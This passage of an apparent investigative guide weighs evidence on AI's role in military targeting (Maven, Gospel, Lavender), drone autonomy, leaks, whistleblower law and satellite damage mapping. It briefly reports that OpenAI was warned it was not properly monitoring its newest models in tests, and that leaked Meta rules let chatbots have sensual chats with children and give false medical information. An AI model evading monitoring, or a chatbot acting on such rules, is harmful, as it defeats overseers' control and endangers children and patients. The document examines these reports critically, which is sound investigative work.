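The effects of the rules and the software may not be separable even then. Under the old rules, a commander might have rejected many of the targets the software found. If a strike needed both the software's detection and the looser rules, removing either would have prevented it, and any death it caused would count as an effect of both.

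### When outsiders don't know which strikes used AI

The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the analysis treats all 153 later strikes as exposed. If AI contributed to only some of them, the others dilute its apparent effect. Suppose the military used AI in 30 percent of the later strikes, and that AI doubled the chance of civilian harm from 14 to 28 percent. The average across all later strikes would be

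0.7 × 14% + 0.3 × 28% = 18%.

An outsider would see a rise of 4 percentage points when the true effect was 14. With 64 strikes before and 153 after, a standard statistical test would detect that rise only about one time in eight. If the outsider knew which strikes had used AI, the test would have about an even chance of detecting the effect from the same strikes.

Dilution also means that very different effects can produce the same observed increase. If AI was the only change, the rise from 14 to 20 percent could have come about in any of these ways.

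| Share of later strikes that used AI | Share of those strikes that harmed civilians |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 10% | 76% |

The top row describes a modest change across the whole campaign, and the bottom row describes a disastrous system that the military seldom used. Shabibi concludes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

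When an operator uses AI almost everywhere, outsiders can lack cases without it for comparison. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The few strikes without Maven would hardly dilute its measured effect, but an analyst would have to compare the campaign with another war, which would have different targets, weapons and rules.

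Outcome data can disappear too. According to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. Anyone who repeats the Somalia analysis with recent strikes will have to rely more on local reports. Airwars uses military statements as one of its sources, so a change in recorded deaths after 2025 could partly reflect the loss of those statements.

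### Bradford Hill's criteria

Hill proposed nine considerations for judging whether an association is likely to be causal, but he did not intend them as rigid rules. Lucas and McMichael, in *Association or causation*, repeat a colleague's description of them as an "aid to thought." The table applies them to the claim that Maven increased civilian harm in Somalia.

| Criterion | Question | Somalia |
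|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the association large? | Strikes more than doubled, but mostly not against the late-2017 baseline. The change in harm per strike is within chance. |
| Consistency | Do other studies and places show the same result? | The analysis covers one country. Maven reached Iraq and Syria the same month, but the campaign against Islamic State was winding down there. |
| Specificity | Is the outcome peculiar to this cause? | No. Air strikes kill civilians with or without AI. |
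| Temporality | Did the cause come first? | Maven came before the later deaths, but strikes had already increased before it arrived. |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know how much the military used Maven in any month. |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Yes. Software could find more targets or misidentify them. |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit other known facts? | Partly. The rise fits Maven's goals, but it also fits the change in the rules. |
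| Experiment | Does harm change when someone adds or removes the exposure? | Nobody has published such a test. |
| Analogy | Have similar causes had similar effects? | At Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle before a deadly strike on it, which is one case and not a rate. |

Plausibility is the strongest of these. According to Manson's book, the first Maven models were less than 30 percent accurate at detection in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. But those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Low accuracy could also mean the software missed real vehicles more often than it detected ones that weren't there, and missed vehicles wouldn't produce extra strikes.

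The order of events counts against the simplest version of the claim, that Maven set off the escalation, but not against a weaker version, that policy started the escalation and Maven later added to it. The best test of the weaker version would be an experiment or a natural experiment. If the military had introduced Maven at one base several months before another, or had switched it off for a while for technical reasons, analysts could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules.

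The data indicate that US strikes and reported civilian deaths in Somalia both rose in the two years after December 2017. They give some reason to suspect that Maven contributed, mainly because the mechanism is plausible, but they are not enough to establish that it did or to estimate its contribution reliably. The figure of 54 deaths is not an upper limit on that contribution, since deaths might have fallen without Maven.

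Shabibi also finds no evidence in Somalia for the claim by advocates of military AI that it makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm. None of the figures shows an improvement, but they don't refute the claim either, because the weaknesses that could hide harm could also hide a benefit. If AI halved the chance of civilian harm from 14 to 7 percent in 30 percent of strikes, the share of all strikes that harm civilians would fall only to about 12 percent, and looser rules could easily have pushed it back up. The military could test the claim much better, because it can find out which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes that did not.

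## Leaks and insider accounts

Airwars could not tell which strikes in Somalia used Maven, but some of the people who ran the software probably could. An analyst sees a score, an engineer sees test results, and a manager writes the rules for using both. Outsiders can learn little of this from a crater or a refusal letter. Chatbot users can read the output themselves, but in most other cases outsiders can show that an operator used AI, and what the system produced, only if an insider talks or hands over documents.

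### How reporters test a source

Suppose a former employee of an insurer tells a reporter that the company's software rejects too many valid claims. The reporter needs to know what job she had and when. A claims handler can describe the screen and the time she had for each file, but she has probably never seen a company-wide error rate. If she left before the insurer replaced its software, her account is about the old version. The reporter can confirm her job with a payslip or staff pass, and can ask for small details to check with someone else, such as the name of an internal form.

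Outsiders separate what an insider saw from what she heard, as they would with any witness. A claim like "Everyone knew it was wrong a third of the time" is hearsay, and it becomes useful only if she can say who measured the errors and how.

A fired employee may want revenge on the insurer and still be telling the truth. The reporter should look hardest for corroboration of claims that serve the employee's desire for revenge, and give more weight to claims that go against her own interests, such as an admission that she approved refusals without reading the file.

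Leaked documents don't rely on a source's memory, but people can forge them, and a genuine document may be a draft that nobody adopted. Reporters compare a document's format and the names in it with other documents from the same office. They then ask the operator for comment, which gives it a chance to point out a fake.

Several sources may also draw on one briefing. If three employees heard at the same meeting that the software was wrong 30 percent of the time, each can confirm what was said there, but the figure still comes from a single source.

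When a source is anonymous, readers have to rely on the reporter's track record and on whatever the article discloses about each source's job.

### The Gospel

On November 30, 2023, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication Local Call published *A mass assassination factory*, by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. The article described Habsora, or the Gospel, an Israeli military system that recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. According to The Conversation, it described the system as generating targets "almost automatically." Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Suchman, a scholar of military technology, singled out his report among the coverage of the war.

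The army had confirmed that the Gospel exists independently of those seven people. Its website had described the system four weeks earlier as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said in an interview that in the 2021 war a "machine" produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. Both statements were boasts, so they are better evidence that the army used such a system than of how well it worked. Neither shows how carefully officers checked each target.

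### Lavender

Abraham's second report, published on April 3, 2024, described Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers, who had all served in the war and worked first-hand with AI targeting, told him about it. According to Fortune (2024), the software learns from data on known militants and gives people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The officers said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people at its peak.

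The six sources had the right access, and some of what they said reflected badly on themselves. But they were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. The Guardian ran its own article the same day, based on interviews that Abraham had shared with it. The Conversation points out that both articles rest on the same sources, so the Guardian's was not independent confirmation. Outsiders also don't know whether any of the six were among the seven sources for the report on the Gospel.

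Some of the best-known details came from one officer, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The officer said they normally spent 20 seconds on each target, to make sure the target was male, and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp."

Other outlets broadened the claims. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) wrote that human reviews were often as brief as 20 seconds, without saying that the figure came from one officer. Democracy Now! said that as many as 37,000 Palestinians were "targeted for assassination," although Lavender had marked them as suspects and the army did not try to kill all of them.

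### What the 10 percent error rate measured

The officers said that Lavender made "errors" in about 10 percent of cases. Abraham reported that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists much more freely.

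The staff who checked the sample counted a person as an error if he or she did not fit the army's own label of "Hamas operative," which is not the same as being a lawful target. One source told Abraham that the people who trained Lavender had used the term loosely and had included civil defense workers in the training data. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defense worker on the list as a correct match. If, for example, one in five of the "correct" matches was someone like this, 28 percent of the people on the list would not have been fighters, though the army's error rate would still be 10 percent.

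The sample was large enough to be informative. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 14 percent. But officers told Abraham that the number of people marked kept changing, because it depended on the score at which the army counted someone as an operative. A lower threshold adds people the software rated as less likely to be operatives, so the error rate on a longer list would probably be higher. Applying the 10 percent error rate to 37,000 people gives 3,700 errors, but this assumes that the army used the same threshold for the sample and the longest list.

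The 10 percent figure is the share of people on the list who were wrongly marked. If there were 3,700 of them, they made up less than 0.2 percent of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million residents, and a spokesman could quote that number just as truthfully. Neither percentage is an error rate for bombing, though the Inquirer's columnist presented the 10 percent as one. The staff checked only the names on the list, not whether the army later hit the right house or who else was inside.

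### The army's denial and later evidence

The Guardian published the army's full reply, which denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. The army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said the database was not a list of operatives it could attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

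These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A database can rank people by scores that are predictions, and directives can require an independent examination even if a hurried officer spends only 20 seconds on it. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, considered both accounts in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) and treated the two systems as decision-support tools, whose lawfulness depends largely on how people use them.

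The flat denial is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In February 2023, more than a year before Abraham's article, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. He described how his team had used machine learning to find unknown Hamas members by starting from known ones, and said that people made the decisions. He had no reason then to support a newspaper's allegations, so the lecture is strong evidence that the army had such a tool.

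Human Rights Watch examined both systems in *Questions and Answers: Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) and warned that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations and could lead to unlawful killings. But it took its description of Lavender largely from earlier reporting and official statements, so it does not independently confirm the officers' figures.

Two American newspapers found new sources. The New York Times, in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024), reported an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Washington Post, in *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (2024), reported on Lavender itself.

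| What Abraham's sources said | Other evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The army uses machine learning to find suspected militants | The Unit 8200 lecture and the Post's sources | Well supported, despite the denial |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | No public record | Open |
| Officers did not have to check its choices thoroughly | The Post reported a rule requiring human intelligence to back up a prediction, but a soldier said some troops ignored it | Supported for some troops, doubtful as a general rule |
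| About 10 percent of marks were errors | The army has published no test | Open |
| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant | The order described by the Times | Largely confirmed |

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed 47,653 people as members of armed groups. This shows that the army kept a list of about the size the officers had described, but not which names software had added. Outsiders still can't show that a Lavender score led to any particular death, because no public evidence links the two.

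### Two leaks that companies partly confirmed

In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages setting out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children and, in some circumstances, to give false medical information. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

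Meta's confirmation establishes that the document was genuine. It also undermines part of Meta's explanation, because Reuters reported that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. They could all have missed a mistake, but the passages were still part of guidance that Meta had adopted.

The second leak concerned a supplier. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, mostly in the Netherlands. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. Some of the intelligence sources said the unit had used the calls to help choose bombing targets.

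Microsoft had announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's August article, it ordered a new review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the article, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off some of the ministry's subscriptions.

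The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal messages, and did not read the customer's content. They could therefore find out how much storage the ministry was paying for, but not whether it contained phone calls. The claim about bombing targets still rests on the intelligence sources. The limits of the method also help explain the reassuring result in May, since a supplier that can't see what its customer stores can easily find "no evidence" of misuse.

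An admission that damages the party making it is strong evidence because that party would rarely make it if it were false. A denial is weak evidence because companies deny both true and false allegations. Suppose a company would admit a true allegation 20 percent of the time and a false one 1 percent of the time. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 20, and raises an undecided person's confidence that the allegation is true from 50 to about 95 percent. A failure to admit it has a ratio of about 0.8, and lowers that person's confidence only from 50 to about 45 percent.

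This reasoning applies only to what the company admits. A company may concede a small point to make its denial of a larger one more believable. Microsoft and Meta also stood to gain from confirming parts of the reports, since each could then announce that it had acted.

### What leaks leave out

A leaker, like an operator, can choose which records to release. An employee who opposes a system may copy the ten worst cases and leave behind the report that puts them in context. People who agree to interviews are also self-selected. Officers who were satisfied with Lavender had little reason to contact Abraham, so six critical accounts can't show what most of its users thought. Reporters can ask for complete documents, including the pages that weaken the story, and look for users the original source didn't suggest.

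Documents often describe policy rather than behavior. Meta's rules show what the company allowed its chatbots to write, but not how often they wrote it to a child. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual conversations with test accounts registered to minors. That was evidence of behavior, but it didn't show how often such conversations happened. The Israeli army's directives are likewise weak evidence that officers examined each target carefully.

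Officials also leak to shift blame. After a bad strike, one official may tell a reporter that the software was at fault, while another blames an analyst or an outdated list. Officials gave conflicting accounts of a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A reporter should ask who would take the blame if the leaked version were untrue. The same question applies to Lavender, because an officer who calls himself a rubber stamp admits to careless work but also shifts some of the responsibility to a machine.

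### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Insiders can lose their jobs for sharing information, or fear that they will. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

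The researchers gave their own accounts of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

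In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Forlini says the leaked story was about whether OpenAI could monitor its latest Astra model. They also warn that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, nobody at OpenAI knows what is allowed.

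In a later account, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI reportedly looked at the researchers' own phones and saw that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. Another later report, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), says the company specifically suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

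Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people who value their privacy use them too. The setting also deletes the text that could have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI right. OpenAI did have reason to worry about security, since Free Press Journal also reports the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. That could explain why OpenAI would be stricter about information, but it is not evidence against the three researchers.

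Wang's account of what OpenAI told her about the email allegation is credible, because repeating the allegation publicly did not benefit her. Her account doesn't establish whether she broke a rule or whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed her. To judge either question, an outsider would need OpenAI's written policies, its investigation file and a record of how it treated other employees who did the same things, all of which OpenAI controls.

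Twenty House Democrats asked for some of this information in a letter dated October 29, with a deadline of November 13. Their letter also shows what insiders can add to a company's official answers. It cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The lawmakers say OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its reply to an earlier congressional letter. However, the public has only a third-hand account of the warnings, since the letter relies on the newspaper, which relies on its sources.

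Even if OpenAI's decision was justified, employees who don't understand it may become more cautious about talking to outside evaluators. Outsiders would then learn less from the fact that no one at the company had raised an alarm.

Contracts can have a similar effect. In 2024, the Press Herald (2024) reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. The same year, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories offered few details. The agreements may explain why, but a warning without details is still hard for outsiders to check.

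### Legal protection for insiders

California and the European Union both had whistleblower rules for AI in force by August 2026. California's are part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power. The EU extended its Whistleblower Directive to cover breaches of the AI Act, and member states apply the directive through their own laws.

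| | California, from January 1, 2026 | EU, from August 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in general, including contractors and former staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over them or power to investigate | The company or a public authority, and the public in some circumstances |
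| What the employer must prove in a dispute | If the report contributed to the punishment, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons | That it had justified grounds unrelated to the report |

The last row matters because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives, so a dismissed worker can seldom prove why she was dismissed. Both laws require her to establish some initial facts and then require the employer to justify what it did. California's law requires the employer to do so with "clear and convincing evidence," a high standard.

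California's protection is otherwise narrow. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't list journalists or independent evaluators among the people an employee can tell, so a researcher who took a concern only to METR could not rely on that part of the law. The insurer's former employee could not rely on it either, because her company doesn't develop frontier models. An older California law protects employees in any industry who report suspected legal violations to the government or to a superior, but it doesn't generally cover leaks to the press.

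The EU directive can protect a worker who goes to the press if authorities have failed to act on a report within the time limit, usually three months, or if the worker has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. It can also apply if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work.

Neither regime would protect an Israeli officer who described a secret targeting system. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and a soldier who discloses classified material can go to prison. In 2011 an Israeli court sentenced Anat Kamm to four and a half years for copying classified documents during her military service and giving them to a reporter at the newspaper Haaretz.

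## Satellite images and weapon remains

Investigators can use craters and bomb fragments as evidence without anyone inside an army risking prison. These traces can show where something exploded, roughly when, how much it destroyed and often what kind of weapon it was. They seldom show how the target was chosen, because a crater looks the same whether a person or software picked the target.

### Mapping damage by radar

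Sharp photographs show damage from above most directly, but clouds block the view and companies can withhold the pictures. Scientific American reported that when timely photographs of Gaza were scarce in late 2023, Corey Scher, then a doctoral student at the City University of New York, and Jamon Van Den Hoek, a geographer at Oregon State University, turned to radar. They used free data from Sentinel-1, a European satellite mission that can observe the ground at night and through cloud.

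Radar damage mapping compares echoes from before and after an attack.

1. The satellite sends out microwave pulses and records each echo's strength and phase, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle. Days later it does the same from almost the same position.
2. Software lines up the two images and calculates how alike the echoes are in each small block of pixels. Specialists call this likeness coherence, and it runs from 0 to 1.
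3. The analyst works out how much coherence normally varies at each spot.
4. Where coherence falls by more than a chosen threshold, the analyst marks probable damage.
5. The analyst lays the marks over a map of buildings and checks them against damage that people have identified in sharp photographs.

For a block of pixels, coherence is

γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²),

where s₁ and s₂ are the echoes from the two passes, written as complex numbers, and the asterisk reverses the sign of the phase. If all the echoes are equally strong, only the changes in phase matter. Take a block of four pixels. If every phase shifts by 30 degrees, the pixels have all changed in the same way and coherence is 1. If three phases stay the same and the fourth shifts by 180 degrees, coherence is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4, or 0.5. If the phases shift by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, it is 0. An intact concrete roof returns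 nearly the same echoes each time, while a collapsed one scatters the pulses differently.

A low threshold catches more damage but produces more false alarms. *Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation* (2025), a study of the 2020 explosion in Beirut, marked a pixel as damaged if coherence fell by more than 0.2 in any of four pairs of images. If each pair had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the combined chance would be about 4 percent.

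Rain, growing plants and cars moving in a car park also lower coherence, as *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (2021) points out. The analyst therefore needs a baseline for each spot. A sudden drop is informative on a roof whose coherence has hardly changed in a year, but means little in a field.

*Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War* (Scher and Van Den Hoek, 2025) estimates new damage week by week through the first year of the war, using a long series of images instead of one pair. Damage rose quickly in the first three months, paused during a temporary ceasefire and later shifted south with the fighting. By the end of that year, an estimated 191,000 buildings, three-fifths of the total, had been damaged or destroyed. The method detected 92.5 percent of the damage in United Nations reference data, with a false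 positive rate of 1.2 percent.

Marks on such a map are more often wrong where fewer buildings are damaged. Suppose an area has 100,000 buildings and both rates apply to whole buildings. If 60,000 are damaged, the method finds 55,500 of them and wrongly marks 480 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 marks is wrong. If only 2,000 are damaged, it finds 1,850 and wrongly marks 1,176 others, so nearly 4 in 10 marks are wrong. The map is therefore better evidence of the scale of destruction in Gaza than of damage to a particular house in a district where few buildings were hit.

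The UN's assessments also contain errors. An analyst looking down at an intact roof can miss a burned-out interior, and radar may miss it too. According to The Debrief, a different radar method, by Racek and colleagues, also came close to the UN's results for Gaza. But all of these methods rely on views from above, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement with a ground survey would be. Barthelme, Scher and colleagues (2026) also note in *InSAR+* that the exact date of damage in a war is often unavailable.

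### What a damage map can say about targeting software

The Gospel recommends buildings to bomb, but a map of damaged buildings doesn't show which ones it recommended. The 191,000 buildings on the map average about 520 a day, five times the 100 targets a day that Aviv Kochavi attributed to a "machine" in the 2021 war. They weren't necessarily all targets, because one large bomb can damage a dozen houses around the one it was meant for. The map also includes damage from artillery, fires and bulldozers without distinguishing between them.

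Even an exact count of air strikes would fit several explanations. The army could have struck faster because software supplied more targets, because it had spent years compiling lists by hand, or because it had more aircraft available. The order that the New York Times described could also have raised the pace, since it let officers accept more civilian deaths from the first day of the war. Suppose a pace this high had a 90 percent chance of occurring with targeting software and a 75 percent chance without it. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise an undecided person's confidence that the army used such software from 50 to about 55 percent.

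A damage map would be much more useful alongside a leaked list of which buildings the Gospel had recommended and when. An outsider could then see how many of those buildings the army destroyed soon afterwards, and compare them with similar buildings not on the list. The map would supply the outcomes, as patient records did for Epic's sepsis scores, but the software's output would still have to come from an insider or the army.

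### Identifying a weapon

Investigators on the ground try to photograph a weapon fragment from several sides, next to a ruler, before anyone moves it. They compare its shape, fins and bolt holes with pictures of known weapons. Markings can narrow the search further. A part number often identifies the model, and many American components also carry a five-character supplier code. A serial or lot number can identify the individual item or its batch, and someone with the sales records may be able to work out who received it.

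Amnesty International used bomb fragments in Sudan to identify guided munitions made in China, according to GIJN's guide to investigating military technology. Amnesty concluded that the United Arab Emirates had almost certainly supplied the Chinese weapons it found, but it could not have identified the supplier from the fragments alone. For one of the weapons, a howitzer called the AH-4, Amnesty relied on trade data that listed the Emirates as the only country to have imported it from China. If other countries had also bought the howitzer, they would have been possible suppliers too.

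Someone can also move a fragment between sites, so investigators check whether it fits the crater and the surrounding damage. From the time they collect it, they keep a chain of custody, which is a record of who held it and when.

An outsider who knows a weapon's model can learn what the weapon is able to do. For most bombs, this reveals little about AI, because any software that helped choose the target is in a distant headquarters. Some drones carry targeting software on board, and their wreckage could in principle contain evidence of how that software behaved.

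### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone from the Turkish state-owned company STM. An operator can fly it manually or let it run autonomously, according to KPBS (2021). STM advertised the drone's use of machine learning and real-time image processing.

The Kargu-2 drone became famous because of one paragraph in a UN report, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The paragraph covers fighting around Tripoli in 2020 between the Turkish-backed government and forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It listed the weapons as unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack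 without a data link to their operators, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability."

The Panel's wording doesn't establish that this was the first autonomous attack on human beings, though many people took it that way. Because of the "or," it isn't clear whether a Kargu-2 or some other aircraft struck any given convoy. The remark about data links concerns how the drones were programmed, and the Panel did not describe a particular flight in which one of them chose a target. It also did not specify whether a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, as Al-Monitor (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted.

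Wreckage can identify the model, and so show that someone had brought Kargu-2s to Libya. It can't show which mode a drone was in. A drone could have reached the same truck in any of these ways:

- An operator watched the video and steered until impact.
- An operator selected the truck on a screen, and the software kept following it after the link dropped.
- The software searched an area and selected the truck by itself.

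The remains of a weapon that hit a truck would look the same whether a person steered it, a person chose the truck and the weapon guided itself, or the weapon chose the truck on its own. Proof that the communications link was down would rule out manual steering, but a person might still have chosen the truck beforehand.

Little further evidence has become public. STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Its chief executive told the Japanese outlet Nikkei in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had reason to advertise autonomy before the Panel's report and to play it down afterwards, and neither its advertising nor its denial is a record of what happened in Libya. The Panel may have had better evidence than it published, such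 as witnesses or a government's intelligence, but no one appears to have released a flight log or onboard video from the attacks.

### What captured electronics can show

ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot used in many small drones, logs every change of flight mode. If the memory survives the explosion and nobody has encrypted it or turned logging off, an investigator may be able to tell whether a person was steering in the last seconds. But the investigator can't tell from the mode alone who chose the target, because the autopilot may have been following commands from a second onboard computer, and only that computer would have any record of why it sent them.

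The war in Ukraine has given analysts far more wreckage to study. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency identified the drone's onboard computer as a Chinese board with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module designed to run AI models. A manufacturer would have little reason to fit such a module to a drone that a person steers throughout its flight, so the part is good evidence that the drone used some kind of AI.

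The module is weaker evidence that the drone selected its own targets. It could also be used to navigate without GPS, by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain, or to follow a target that a person has chosen. Ukraine is also an interested party, because it is fighting the army that uses the drone. To show that a particular V2U picked its own target, analysts would have to recover its software and logs and find that no operator's command came before the choice. No examination published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Captured electronics have therefore been more useful for showing what a type of drone can do than what an individual drone did.

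### The gas turbines in Memphis

Some claims by AI companies are easier to test with physical evidence. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data center in South Memphis and brought in gas turbines to power it. In January 2025 it applied for air permits for 15 turbines, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). On April 9 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposes the project, obtained aerial photographs showing 35. Days later Memphis mayor Paul Young said only 15 were running, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

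SELC commissioned thermal images to test the mayor's claim, because a turbine can look much the same in an ordinary photograph whether it is on or off. The images, dated April 24, showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat.

If the mayor's figure had been correct when the images were taken, about 20 turbines should have been cold. One or two might still have been warm after shutting down, but it's very unlikely that 18 were. xAI could have switched on more turbines after the mayor spoke, and a single flight doesn't show how many ran on an average day. SELC had an interest in a high count, but it released the images, so others could check the count.

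In June 2025 xAI said that its temporary generators complied with all applicable laws, but it did not say how many had been running. County health officials had said that turbines on a site for less than a year did not need a permit, and in July they gave xAI a permit for 15. Thermal images can't show whether the other turbines also needed permits, because that depends on how the law treats temporary equipment.

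The dispute has since spread to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines for a second data center. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports on thermal drone footage of the site. According to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*, the NAACP has sued over 27 turbines that it says have no air permit. All of this evidence concerns the power plants. A thermal camera can't show how xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers a question, or even which model the data center's chips are running.

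### Who controls the images

SELC could hire an aircraft to fly over Memphis, but outsiders can't usually do that in a war zone. They depend on satellite companies and governments, which have often limited what outsiders can see. From the late 1990s, US law barred American companies from selling images of Israel and the Palestinian territories that were sharper than those on sale elsewhere, and regulators didn't relax the limit until 2020. In late 2023 Planet Labs and other companies restricted or delayed detailed images of Gaza, according to Opinio Juris (2025). Journalists investigating the deaths of colleagues there complained in Forbidden Stories' *Gaza Project* (2024) that they had asked another American company, Maxar, for a single image and had received no reply after more than three months.

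The restrictions grew during the 2026 war with Iran.

| Start | Restriction |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Planet delays new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours |
| Later in March | Planet lengthens the delay to 14 days and extends it across the Middle East |
| March 28 | The EU delays Sentinel images of Gaza and nearby areas by 24 hours, without announcing it |
| April 4 | Planet withholds images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely, including those taken since March 9 |
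| July 15 | The EU delays Sentinel images of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours |

Planet said it was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers, according to Shakil (2026). Vantor, formerly Maxar, had also restricted access but denied doing so at the government's request, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). The US government is the largest customer of both companies, so there may be little practical difference between a government request and a company's own policy.

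Planet could still release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest, according to *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request*. This could help journalists but also allows selective disclosure. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring access. In November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) still described the restoration as partial.

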